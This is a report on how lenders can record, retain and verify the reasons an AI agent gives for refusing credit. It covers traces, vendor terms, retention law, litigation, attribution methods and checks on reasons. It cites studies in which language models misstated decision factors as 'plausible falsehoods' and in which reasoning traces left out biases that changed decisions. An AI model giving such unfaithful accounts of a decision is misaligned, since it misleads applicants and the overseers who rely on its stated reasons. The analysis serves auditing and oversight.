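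Some decisions may come with no summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* says the summary can be empty when a request is simple, and Anthropic's models can skip the reasoning step for such requests. A lending decision may be simple enough for this to happen if it only requires comparing eight months in a job with a twelve-month minimum.

Several of Anthropic's newer models also write progress updates between tool calls, such as a note that the credit report has arrived and the bank statements come next. The model writes these for the person watching the agent, not as reasoning. A lender that turns on reasoning summaries receives them in the same format as the updates and cannot tell the two apart, so it could easily file a progress update as the reason for a refusal.

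After a tool call, the lender's software sends the encrypted text back unchanged, and the vendor's server decrypts it so the model can continue its reasoning. The lender can store the text but cannot read it.

The lender could send the encrypted reasoning back weeks later and ask why the model refused the applicant. The answer would be an after-the-fact rationale, but the model could draw on its earlier reasoning. However, OpenAI removes the old reasoning if the customer has moved to another model family or, on its newest models, if anyone has edited the earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic drops reasoning that the new model cannot read, without an error message. If the reasoning has been removed, the lender would still get a fluent answer, but it would be based only on the file and the outcome.

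Asking the model for its raw reasoning is unlikely to help. Anthropic warns that some of its models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from bypassing safeguards to extract protected reasoning.

### Vendors' terms on credit and insurance decisions

The vendors also restrict automated decisions. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in credit or insurance without human review. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions in finance or insurance that materially harm people's rights, unless a human supervises them.

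Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must meaningfully review the model's recommendation to approve or deny credit, and have authority to change it, before a lender acts on it. The lender must also clearly tell the applicant that it used AI, which Regulation B does not require. The policy waives the review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but does not list loan approvals among them. The requirements do not apply when the model only applies a fixed rule and exercises no judgement about the person.

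The hypothetical lender's agent refused the loan by itself, which would breach all three vendors' terms. If the agent had only passed on a rule engine's "decline", Anthropic's requirements would not have applied. An applicant cannot normally enforce a contract between a lender and its vendor, but the vendor can cut off the lender's access. If the lender complies, an officer will take part in the decision, and the lender must record that officer's reasons. If the officer merely signs off on the agent's recommendation, the lender will have broken the terms and will still have to find out why the agent recommended refusal.

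### Models the lender runs itself

The lender can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The lender then receives every token of the trace and can keep the exact version of the model that made the decision. It can also record the model's internal activations, which the probe experiments described earlier require.

OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss, expose their full chain of thought, although OpenAI does not intend it to be shown to end users. To run them, the lender has to supply the hardware, security and maintenance, and they may be less capable than the best closed models.

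### Why one trace does not cover an agent's decision

So far the invented agent has been a single model with one trace. A real agent may divide the work among several models and subagents, which are separate runs that each handle part of the task and return the results. Suppose the lender's agent follows the steps below.

| Step | Record that can answer "why?" |
|---|---|
| One model takes monthly debts of $1,840 from the credit report | The report and the figure the model extracted |
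| A calculator returns 46% | The action log |
| A subagent reads the bank statements and reports returned payments | The statements, its instructions and its report, plus its own trace if available |
| The software shortens the history to save space | The text before and after |
| The main model writes "refuse" | No record settles this, but the trace and reruns are evidence |
| A loan officer approves the refusal | The officer's own note |
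| Another model drafts the notice | The reasons and instructions it received |

The trace of one step may not reveal a mistake made in an earlier one. Suppose an applicant's bank statements show that her bank returned some payments by mistake and later reversed the returns, but the subagent reports only "returned payments within 90 days". The main model refuses her application because of those payments, and its trace gives them as the reason. The trace is faithful, but it doesn't show that the returned payments were not her fault. To discover that, the lender would have to compare the subagent's report with the statements.

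The main model may not have its own earlier reasoning when it decides. By default, OpenAI's models released before GPT-5.6 do not carry reasoning from one turn of a conversation into the next. Anthropic's older models also drop it, and customers can clear it from newer models to save space. If the agent formed a negative view of the applicant's debts in an early turn, the final trace could start from a shortened history in which that view appears as a settled fact.

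The action log connects these pieces if it records which model wrote each text and what that model had been given. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, warned in its 2026 oversight report that multi-step reasoning by AI agents can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It also described logging prompts, outputs and the model version used as a possible safeguard.

### A second run can give another answer

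A lender that has no trace of a decision might run the agent again on the same file and keep the new trace. But that trace describes a new decision, which may have different reasons or a different outcome.

The main cause is sampling. The software picks each token from several likely ones, so one run may begin with her employment and another with her debts, and each opening makes different conclusions more likely. In the invented reruns, the agent refused the original file in 47 of 50 runs. If *p* is the probability of refusal, the chance that two runs disagree is:

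*2p(1 − p)*

With *p* = 0.94, this is about 11%. For the version with debts at 40% of income, which the agent refused in 21 of 50 runs, it is about 49%, so a rerun would reproduce the first outcome only about half the time.

Many developers used to reduce this variation by lowering the temperature setting, which makes the software favour the most likely token, but Anthropic's newer models accept only the default temperature.

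Even the lowest temperature does not guarantee the same result. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent an open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then began to diverge because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 replies matched. A lender could make the same change to a model it runs itself, but not to a closed model run by a vendor.

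These differences can change a judgement as well as its wording. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 legal questions taken from real cases, with the temperature at zero. When given the same question repeatedly, the models sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other. The models are old and the questions were chosen to be difficult, so the results do not show how often a current agent would reach different decisions on the same loan application. Borderline applications are the most likely to be affected.

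The inputs can also change. A credit report fetched in March may differ from the one the agent read in January, so the lender has to save what each tool returned. The model may also become unavailable, because a vendor that lets customers choose a dated version still eventually retires old ones. Meanwhile, an applicant can ask for her reasons up to 60 days after the notice and sue under the ECOA for five years.

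Repeated runs therefore cannot replace a lost record of what the agent read and wrote when it refused her.

### How long the firm must keep the records

| Rule | Minimum period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, consumer credit | 25 months after the notice | The application, information used in evaluating it, and the stated reasons |
| Colorado's ADMT act | 3 years | Records that show compliance |
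| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 6 months | Automatically generated logs under the deployer's control |

Regulation B requires a lender to keep any "written or recorded information used in evaluating the application", though it does not mention reasoning traces. This wording naturally describes an agent's memo that an officer read, and probably a trace or summary that the lender received. The encrypted reasoning, which the lender cannot read, may also qualify because the model used it to continue evaluating the application.

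When software makes a decision using only the items entered into it, the official commentary to Regulation B lets the lender keep those items instead of the whole application. That rule suits a scoring model with 20 fixed inputs better than an agent that chooses which documents to open. Regulation B does not clearly require a lender to obtain a trace that its vendor never supplied.

The 25-month retention period is a minimum. A lender that learns it is under investigation must keep the records until the matter ends. Since applicants have five years to sue, a lender that deletes everything after 25 months could face a claim nearly three years later with no record of why it refused the loan.

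The AI Act's logs record events that help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not expressly require them to include written reasoning. Financial firms already covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with their other regulatory documents. The EU has postponed these duties, among others, until December 2027. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, so a lender needs a reason to keep traces for years, such as defending against possible claims.

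A firm should not rely on the vendor's copy of the trace. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless the law or a safety need requires longer, and by default stores data from its main interface for at least 30 days. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that, for customers with a zero data retention agreement, the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. Banks may want that arrangement for confidentiality, but they would then hold the only copy.

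In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions. Its *API and data retention* says the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for certain models that require 30 days' retention. On either description, the vendor's copy will normally be gone about two years before Regulation B would let the lender delete its own.

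### Giving the trace to the applicant

A US lender does not have to attach the trace to its notice. But a claimant can demand the trace under ERISA, and the GDPR may entitle an applicant to a copy of the personal data in it.

The trace may also contain other people's data. The invented applicant's bank statements might name a sister who pays half the rent, and an agent checking her employment might quote her manager. Under the GDPR, the applicant's right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, so the lender may have to remove those passages, but it can't withhold the rest for that reason. If the lender objects that the trace reveals its trade secrets, under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling the authority or court decides what the applicant may see.

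A trace may contain sensitive information about the applicant. An agent might infer an illness from her payments to a clinic and write this down. The lender would then hold a health record it never meant to create.

### Traces in litigation

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents that the other possesses or controls, unless they are privileged or producing them would be a disproportionate burden. A trace the lender has saved would normally qualify. Once the lender reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop routinely deleting such records. If it loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the lender only if the lender meant to deprive the other side of them.

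A saved trace can damage the lender if it contradicts the notice, for example by citing the applicant's debts when the notice cited only her employment. It can also damage the lender if it contains an unlawful ground, such as "recently married, may soon have children and stop work". Regulation B forbids lenders from assuming that someone's income will fall because she may have children.

The lender could cite the research on unfaithful traces to argue that the sentence had not affected the decision. The argument is fair in principle, and rerunning the agent without the detail might support it, but it would be much less convincing from a lender that had copied its notices from the same traces. A trace that mentions nothing unlawful would not clear the lender either, because in the loan experiments models often left out the religion or gender that had changed their decisions.

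A lender might therefore prefer to leave the summaries switched off. That would leave less evidence against it, but also less to support its own account, and it would still have a duty to give accurate reasons. The other side in a lawsuit could also subpoena the vendor. Anthropic's servers can decrypt the reasoning when a customer sends it back, so the other side might ask a court to order Anthropic to decrypt it for the lawsuit.

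No reported ruling yet appears to address a lender's or insurer's reasoning traces, but courts have treated other AI records as ordinary evidence. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September 2025. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, despite users' privacy interests.

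A firm may also have to disclose analysis it carries out after a complaint. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a criminal defendant could not withhold documents he had created with Claude on his own initiative and later sent to his lawyers. If a compliance manager asks a chatbot whether a refusal was illegal, the answer may not be confidential either.

Regulation B lets a lender keep the results of a voluntary self-test privileged if the test creates new information about its ECOA compliance and the lender takes appropriate corrective action on any likely violation. Rerunning an agent on altered files could qualify, because the results are not in any loan file. Tests that the lender uses to choose the reasons for a particular notice would be harder to protect, because they are part of handling the application. The lender also loses the privilege if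 it uses the results in its defence.

A lender that offers its agent's trace as proof of why it refused an applicant may need evidence that such traces reflect the real reasons. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for comment. The rule would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the reliability standard for expert testimony, if an expert giving the same evidence would have to meet that standard.

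## Can a system be built so that its stated reasons are true?

A lender that saves every trace can prove what its agent wrote, but not that the stated reasons are true. It has more influence over whether they are true when it designs the system, because it can then choose what determines the outcome and where the reasons come from.

| Design | What determines the outcome | Where the reasons come from |
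|---|---|---|
| Rules or a scorecard | A fixed calculation | The same calculation, which a language model puts into words |
| Machine-learning score | A model trained on past loans | An attribution method such as SHAP |
| Coded findings | A program that sees only the findings an agent selected | Those findings |
| Tested reasons | The agent | The agent's trace, which the lender checks by rerunning altered files |
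| Internal readout | The agent | Tools that examine the model's internal activity |

### Rules or a scorecard decide

In the simplest design, an agent collects the figures required by the lender's rules, such as monthly debts, income and time in the job. Ordinary software applies the rules and returns the outcome and each rule the applicant failed to meet. A language model then turns that result into a letter. Once the agent has collected the figures, nothing else can affect the outcome, so the lender can list every possible reason in advance.

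The figures can be wrong. If the agent misread debts of $1,480 a month as $1,840, the applicant's debts would appear to be 46% of her income instead of 37%, and the software would refuse her. "Excessive obligations" would be the real reason for the refusal, but she would be more likely to spot the mistake if the letter included the figure.

The rules may be wrong too, especially if a language model drafted them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads legislation and official guidance and writes eligibility rules as code, citing a source for each criterion. A solver, a program that applies logical rules exactly, then decides each case. If the model overlooks an exception, the solver will refuse people who should have qualified under it. Refusal letters can still truthfully name the rule the solver applied, and a caseworker can check that rule against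 the cited source. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that existing systems of this kind check decisions or rules, but not whether public agencies' letters meet the legal requirements for an explanation.

### Ranking the reasons on a scorecard

An applicant can lose points on many scorecard factors, so the lender has to work out which ones were the principal reasons. Suppose the hypothetical lender replaces its three limits with a scorecard and approves anyone who scores at least 600. The applicant scores 570, with a total of 50 points for her debts, employment and returned payments, and 520 for everything else.

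| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Shortfall from maximum | Average near the cutoff | Shortfall from that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly debts | 20 | 60 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Time in job | 15 | 40 | 25 | 38 | 23 |
| Returned payments | 15 | 30 | 15 | 25 | 10 |

Her largest shortfall is on debts when measured against the maximum, but on employment when measured against applicants who scored at or just above 600, because most of them have nearly full marks for employment.

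The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B gives two examples of acceptable methods, which are comparing the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score and comparing her with the average for all applicants. The lender could use either, but these two methods can also give different results. If all applicants averaged 42, 33 and 26 points on the three factors, her shortfalls would be 22, 18 and 11, and debts would come first again. Comparing her with the maximum is not one of the examples, so it is acceptable only if it produces "substantially similar" results to one of them.

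Here the choice of comparison matters only if the notice gives a single reason, because all three comparisons put debts and employment in the top two. The lender could also avoid the problem by listing all three factors. But on a scorecard with 20 factors, the comparison could determine which four the applicant is told about.

She also can't learn from the ranking what would be enough to get the loan. Full marks for employment would raise her score to 595, which is still a refusal, while full marks for debts would raise it to 610, which is enough. The comparison with applicants near the cutoff still puts employment first because it measures how she differs from people who narrowly passed. If those people score 600 on average, they earn 98 points on the three factors and 502 on the rest. She earns 18 more than they do on the rest, which makes up for part of her 48-point shortfall on the three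 factors.

CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, an archived post, says the two example methods date from 1982 and acknowledges that lenders may be unsure how to apply them to AI models. The methods assume that each factor has its own points, but in many machine-learning models they don't.

### A machine-learning model decides and SHAP supplies the reasons

A machine-learning model can weight the same fact differently depending on the rest of the file. Eight months in a job might matter a great deal for someone with high debts but hardly at all for someone with none. The lender therefore needs an attribution method to divide the score among the factors before it can choose its reason codes.

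Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for this, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines in detail. The software groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It takes a reference profile that the lender would approve and replaces its factors one at a time with the applicant's own, recording how much the predicted risk changes at each step. Because the result depends on the order, it averages over every possible order. The factors with the largest averages become the reasons in the notice. For two factors, A and B, the share of A is:

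*share of A = ½ × [risk with A − risk with neither] + ½ × [risk with A and B − risk with B]*

These shares, known as Shapley values, are the basis of SHAP. They always add up to the whole difference in score between the applicant and the reference profile. But the factors with the largest shares aren't always the ones that would help her most if she corrected them.

An example from the same paper shows how this can happen. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. For the short credit history, the formula gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2.

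| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the credit bureau had misreported how much credit the applicant was using, the notice would not prompt her to check that entry, even though correcting it would lower her risk the most.

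Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. If the model added the 4 units when *either* factor was present, correcting only one of them would change nothing, so both would score zero and the notice would mention neither. The paper concludes that the purposes of the notice are a reason not to rely on Shapley shares alone, but do not provide a rule to replace them.

The choice of reference profile matters as much here as it does on a scorecard. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a profile better than average on every input, but allowed for others. *Navigating Disagreement* argues for a profile close to the cutoff, because a notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her.

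Even then, the main reason given can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a serious recent delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her delinquency accounted for the largest part of the gap. When the same model compared her with those who had more similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average, her use of revolving credit accounted for the largest part, although her file had not changed. A lender should therefore fix the comparison group in its policy before it sees any results, so that it cannot choose the group that gives the most convenient reason.

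### When attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can also rank the factors differently for the same model. LIME, one such method, makes many slightly altered copies of a file, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared LIME with SHAP on a credit model they trained on public loan data. Eight factors appeared in both methods' top ten, but in very different orders. LIME's top factor, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP.

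Both rankings can be correct, because the methods measure different things about the model. But a lender with room for four reasons still has to choose which ones to list. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on artificial data and found that none was best in every setting, so a lender should measure how well its chosen method works on its own model instead of relying on the method's reputation.

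*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared tree-based, linear and neural models and found that equally accurate models can also yield different explanations for the same prediction. This disagreement is less of a problem for the accuracy of a notice, because under Regulation B the reasons depend on what the lender's own model scored, not on what another model would have scored. The lender must therefore calculate the reasons from the model that made the decision, not from a simpler one that usually agrees with it.

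An accurate attribution can still omit an earlier cause. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a past default ranked sixteenth out of 17 inputs, while the loan's internal grade ranked second. The grade already reflected the borrower's credit history, so past defaults probably influenced many decisions through it. A notice that gave "loan grade" as the reason would be true of the model, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from it. It might also amount to citing the lender's internal standards, which is not sufficient under Regulation B. The lender would have to identify the facts that led to the grade.

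### Whether an explanation can show that the decision was wrong

A refused applicant may want to prove that the lender misjudged her. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual explanation methods can't provide that proof.

Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. If larger loans are in fact riskier, the model must be wrong about someone with a similar file, but it may still be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other methods: counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar file that would have succeeded, and Anchors, which identify facts that almost always lead to the same decision in similar files. They consider one Shapley-based method weaker still, because it relies on the model's predictions for people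 very unlike the applicant.

They propose other evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. The applicant could show that a fact in her file was wrong and that correcting it would have changed the decision, or that the model left out information that outweighs what it used. She could also show that equally good models give different answers about her. Suppose the lender could just as well have used any of 100 models, of which 60 would refuse her and 40 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 40% chance of picking a wrong one.

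This is a sound objection to using SHAP values to appeal a decision, but not to using them in a notice. A notice has to report why the lender refused the applicant, whether or not the refusal was justified. The reason code can also help her find the first kind of evidence, for instance if the lender recorded 8 months in her job instead of 18. To show that the error mattered, she would need to know what the model would have decided with the right figure, so Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting people test a limited number of alternative inputs.

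### When the letter misstates the reasons

A lender can have the right reasons from its rules or from SHAP and still send the wrong ones if a language model writes the letter. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained four prediction models on data about credit, employment and education. They took 100 people with unfavourable results from each dataset, gave five language models each person's profile and three most important SHAP factors, and asked the language models to explain the decision.

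| Language model | Facts stated correctly | Direction correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

"Direction" means whether a factor counted for or against the person. In 86% of the errors of direction, the language model presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods" because they fit what a reader would expect.

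In the employment data, for instance, having between one and five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better. More women than men had that amount of experience, so the model got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The errors came from how it treated experience, not from the employee's sex, but women still received false explanations more often.

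Some language models added reasons that the prediction model had not used. When the prompt included a student's poor health, GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that this could affect the result, although the prompt also stated that the prediction model had not used health. Removing health from the prompt almost eliminated these statements. A lender should therefore give the letter-writing model only the facts needed for the letter.

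Pratama and Tseng describe a worse failure in one case. Their credit model predicted a 94% risk of default for an applicant with an income of $92,000 who asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The size of the loan contributed most to that figure, but the language model's explanation omitted it. The explanation instead attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the predicted risk, even though the prompt had correctly stated whether the main factors raised or lowered it. The language model was small and old, and one case cannot show how often this happens.

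They suggest three automatic checks:

- every factor in the letter was among those supplied
- each factor has the right direction
- the most important factor appears.

If a letter fails these checks, the software can send a standard template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that sends the errors back to the language model with instructions for correcting them. The checks compare the letter with the attribution, so they can't detect errors in the attribution.

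A lender with only three rules hardly needs a language model for this step. Only seven combinations of broken rules can lead to a refusal, and an employee could write and check all seven letters in an afternoon.

### The agent selects findings and a program computes the outcome

Some decisions need an agent to interpret documents, for example to judge whether an applicant has explained her returned payments. The lender can still limit how the agent affects the outcome by making it choose from a list of coded findings, such as "debts above 43% of income" or "returned payments without an adequate explanation". The agent attaches a quotation from the file to each finding. A separate program, which sees the findings but not the file or the trace, computes the outcome:

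*outcome = program(findings)*

This guarantees that applicants with the same findings get the same outcome, and that the notice can list the findings that produced it. If the agent noticed an applicant's religion, that could change the outcome only by changing a finding.

The separate program is essential. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 open models followed their own checklists when they had to work out the result themselves. In one task, a model marked a chemistry answer by filling in a true-or-false checklist and then gave a grade. The researchers changed some items and asked for the grade again. The correct grade followed from the changed checklist by simple arithmetic.

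The models often gave results that matched their original checklists but did not follow the edited ones. On a fact-checking task, their answers matched their original checklists about 72% of the time, but matched both the original and edited versions only about 49% of the time. Stronger instructions to follow the checklist helped in some cases and hurt in others. The models also responded less reliably when an edit corrected a mistake than when it introduced one. A loan officer who corrects an error in an agent's checklist therefore can't assume that the agent's recommendation will change.

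When the models passed the checklist to a separate tool that computed the result, most of the gaps fell below 3 percentage points, though some small models still copied the checklist incorrectly. The models were older open ones run without their extended reasoning modes, so newer ones may follow their checklists better. A program that computes the outcome does not depend on how well the model follows its checklist.

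*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that checks medical bills. A program checks fixed rules, such as the maximum number of times a doctor can charge for a service. A language model judges whether the patient's notes support each item, contradict it or leave out required information. If it judges that the notes support or contradict an item, it must supply a word-for-word quotation. Without a quotation, the program records the finding as incomplete and will not approve the bill.

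The table compares this system with language models that received the same rules and made the whole decision themselves.

| Model | Correct out of 36, findings and program | Correct out of 36, model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 | 35 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 | 19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 | 32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 | 32 |

The design made decisions traceable but not consistently more accurate. Some of the errors came from the quotation requirement, which overrode 21 of the models' findings across two versions of the system, 19 of which had been right. But the program also prevented an inconsistency. When one bill contained a code that was not in the catalogue, Qwen3 14B, working without the program, noted that no rule applied but still approved the bill. When the program determined the outcome, the result followed from the missing rule. The cases were artificial, and each model ran only once.

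The findings may depend on influences that nobody has stated. Suppose two applicants both blame their bank for a returned payment, and the agent accepts the explanation only from the one who writes formally. The program will correctly refuse the other applicant for "returned payments without an adequate explanation", and the notice will not mention her writing style. Quoting her doesn't solve this, because she did write the quoted words. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of the same problem in mortgage refusals, where the codes that models chose varied with the applicant's neighbourhood.

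The lender can reduce this risk by using findings that software can recalculate. The software can compute the debt ratio and the months in the job from the documents, and reject any finding that does not match. Fewer findings then depend on the agent's judgement, and the lender can test those separately.

### The agent decides freely and the lender tests its reasons

If the agent makes the whole decision, the lender can check the agent's stated reasons with the kind of reruns described earlier. To use these reruns as a routine control, the lender would need to do them before sending the notice, under rules it has set in advance.

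For each refusal, software could create one version of the file that corrects the cited fault, one in which that fault is the only one, and one with a change that should not matter. *HOLogicBench* (2026) includes a similar control in its tests on 250 legal and financial cases, pairing an edit that should change the right answer with one that should not. If an agent changes its decision as often after a harmless edit as after a relevant one, the result is weak evidence that the relevant fact affected the decision.

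The edits have to be consistent. A lender that changes the applicant's time in her job from 8 months to 12 would also have to change the start date in her contract and add salary payments to her bank statements. Otherwise, the agent might refuse her because her documents contradict each other. Keeping the edits consistent is easy with a 20-field form but much harder with 60 pages of statements.

Running the original and three altered versions 50 times each takes 200 runs per refusal, or 200,000 a month for a lender that refuses 1,000 people. The lender could save money by testing a random sample of 50 refusals. If five failed, it could estimate that roughly 100 of the month's 1,000 notices were false, but it would not know which ones. A sample can help the lender decide whether to keep using the agent, but to rely on the reasons in each notice, the lender has to test every refusal.

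There is some evidence that tests like these improve explanations. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that helps investigators sort alerts about possible money laundering. The system removes evidence that the model cited and checks whether the explanation changes. It also tests the model's claims about what would reverse the decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding these checks to a system that only retrieved evidence raised the score for responding properly to missing evidence from 0.57 to 0.76, and the score for correct claims about reversals from 0.41 to 0.58. Even with these improvements, a lender could not send out notices with anything like that many errors, so it would have to hold back the reasons that failed the tests.

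*Project Ariadne* (2026) alters the reasoning instead of the file, replacing one step in an agent's trace with a contradictory one and rerunning the agent from that point. This test shows whether the agent's answer depended on that step but, like the damaged-trace tests described earlier, it can't reveal an influence the trace omits. It also requires a raw trace that the lender can edit.

A lender that tests the agent's stated reasons by altering only the cited facts can reject false reasons, but it can't be sure that the remaining ones are complete. It also needs a procedure for refusals whose reasons fail the test. It could run more tests to look for the real cause, or give the file to a loan officer who decides again without seeing the agent's recommendation and records the reasons.

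### Tools that read the model's internal activity

Researchers hope that looking inside the model will let them avoid guessing which facts to test. The probes described earlier don't identify the cause of an answer, but a technique called activation patching can test a cause directly. The lender would run the model on the original file, with debts at 46% of income, and on a version with debts changed to 40%. It would then copy part of the model's internal activity from the second run into the first. If this made the model less likely to refuse, the copied activity probably carried information about the debts that affected the decision.

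Like a probe, this method normally works only on a model the lender runs itself. The result is also hard to turn into a reason. Somov and colleagues point out that the effects of such methods are hard to match to meaningful steps in the reasoning, so a subject specialist can't easily use them to correct a decision. A finding that activity in layer 30 lowered the chance of refusal would mean nothing to an applicant. The lender could connect that activity to the applicant's debts only because it had changed the debts in the first place.

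No current tool of this kind guarantees a complete list of reasons. Researchers found the shortcut in the earlier addition example, but a refusal may depend on dozens of facts across many documents. For now, these tools would be more useful to a lender for choosing what to test next. If a probe suggested that the agent had leaned towards refusal as soon as it read the bank statements, the lender could start by altering those, even if the trace mentioned only the applicant's employment.
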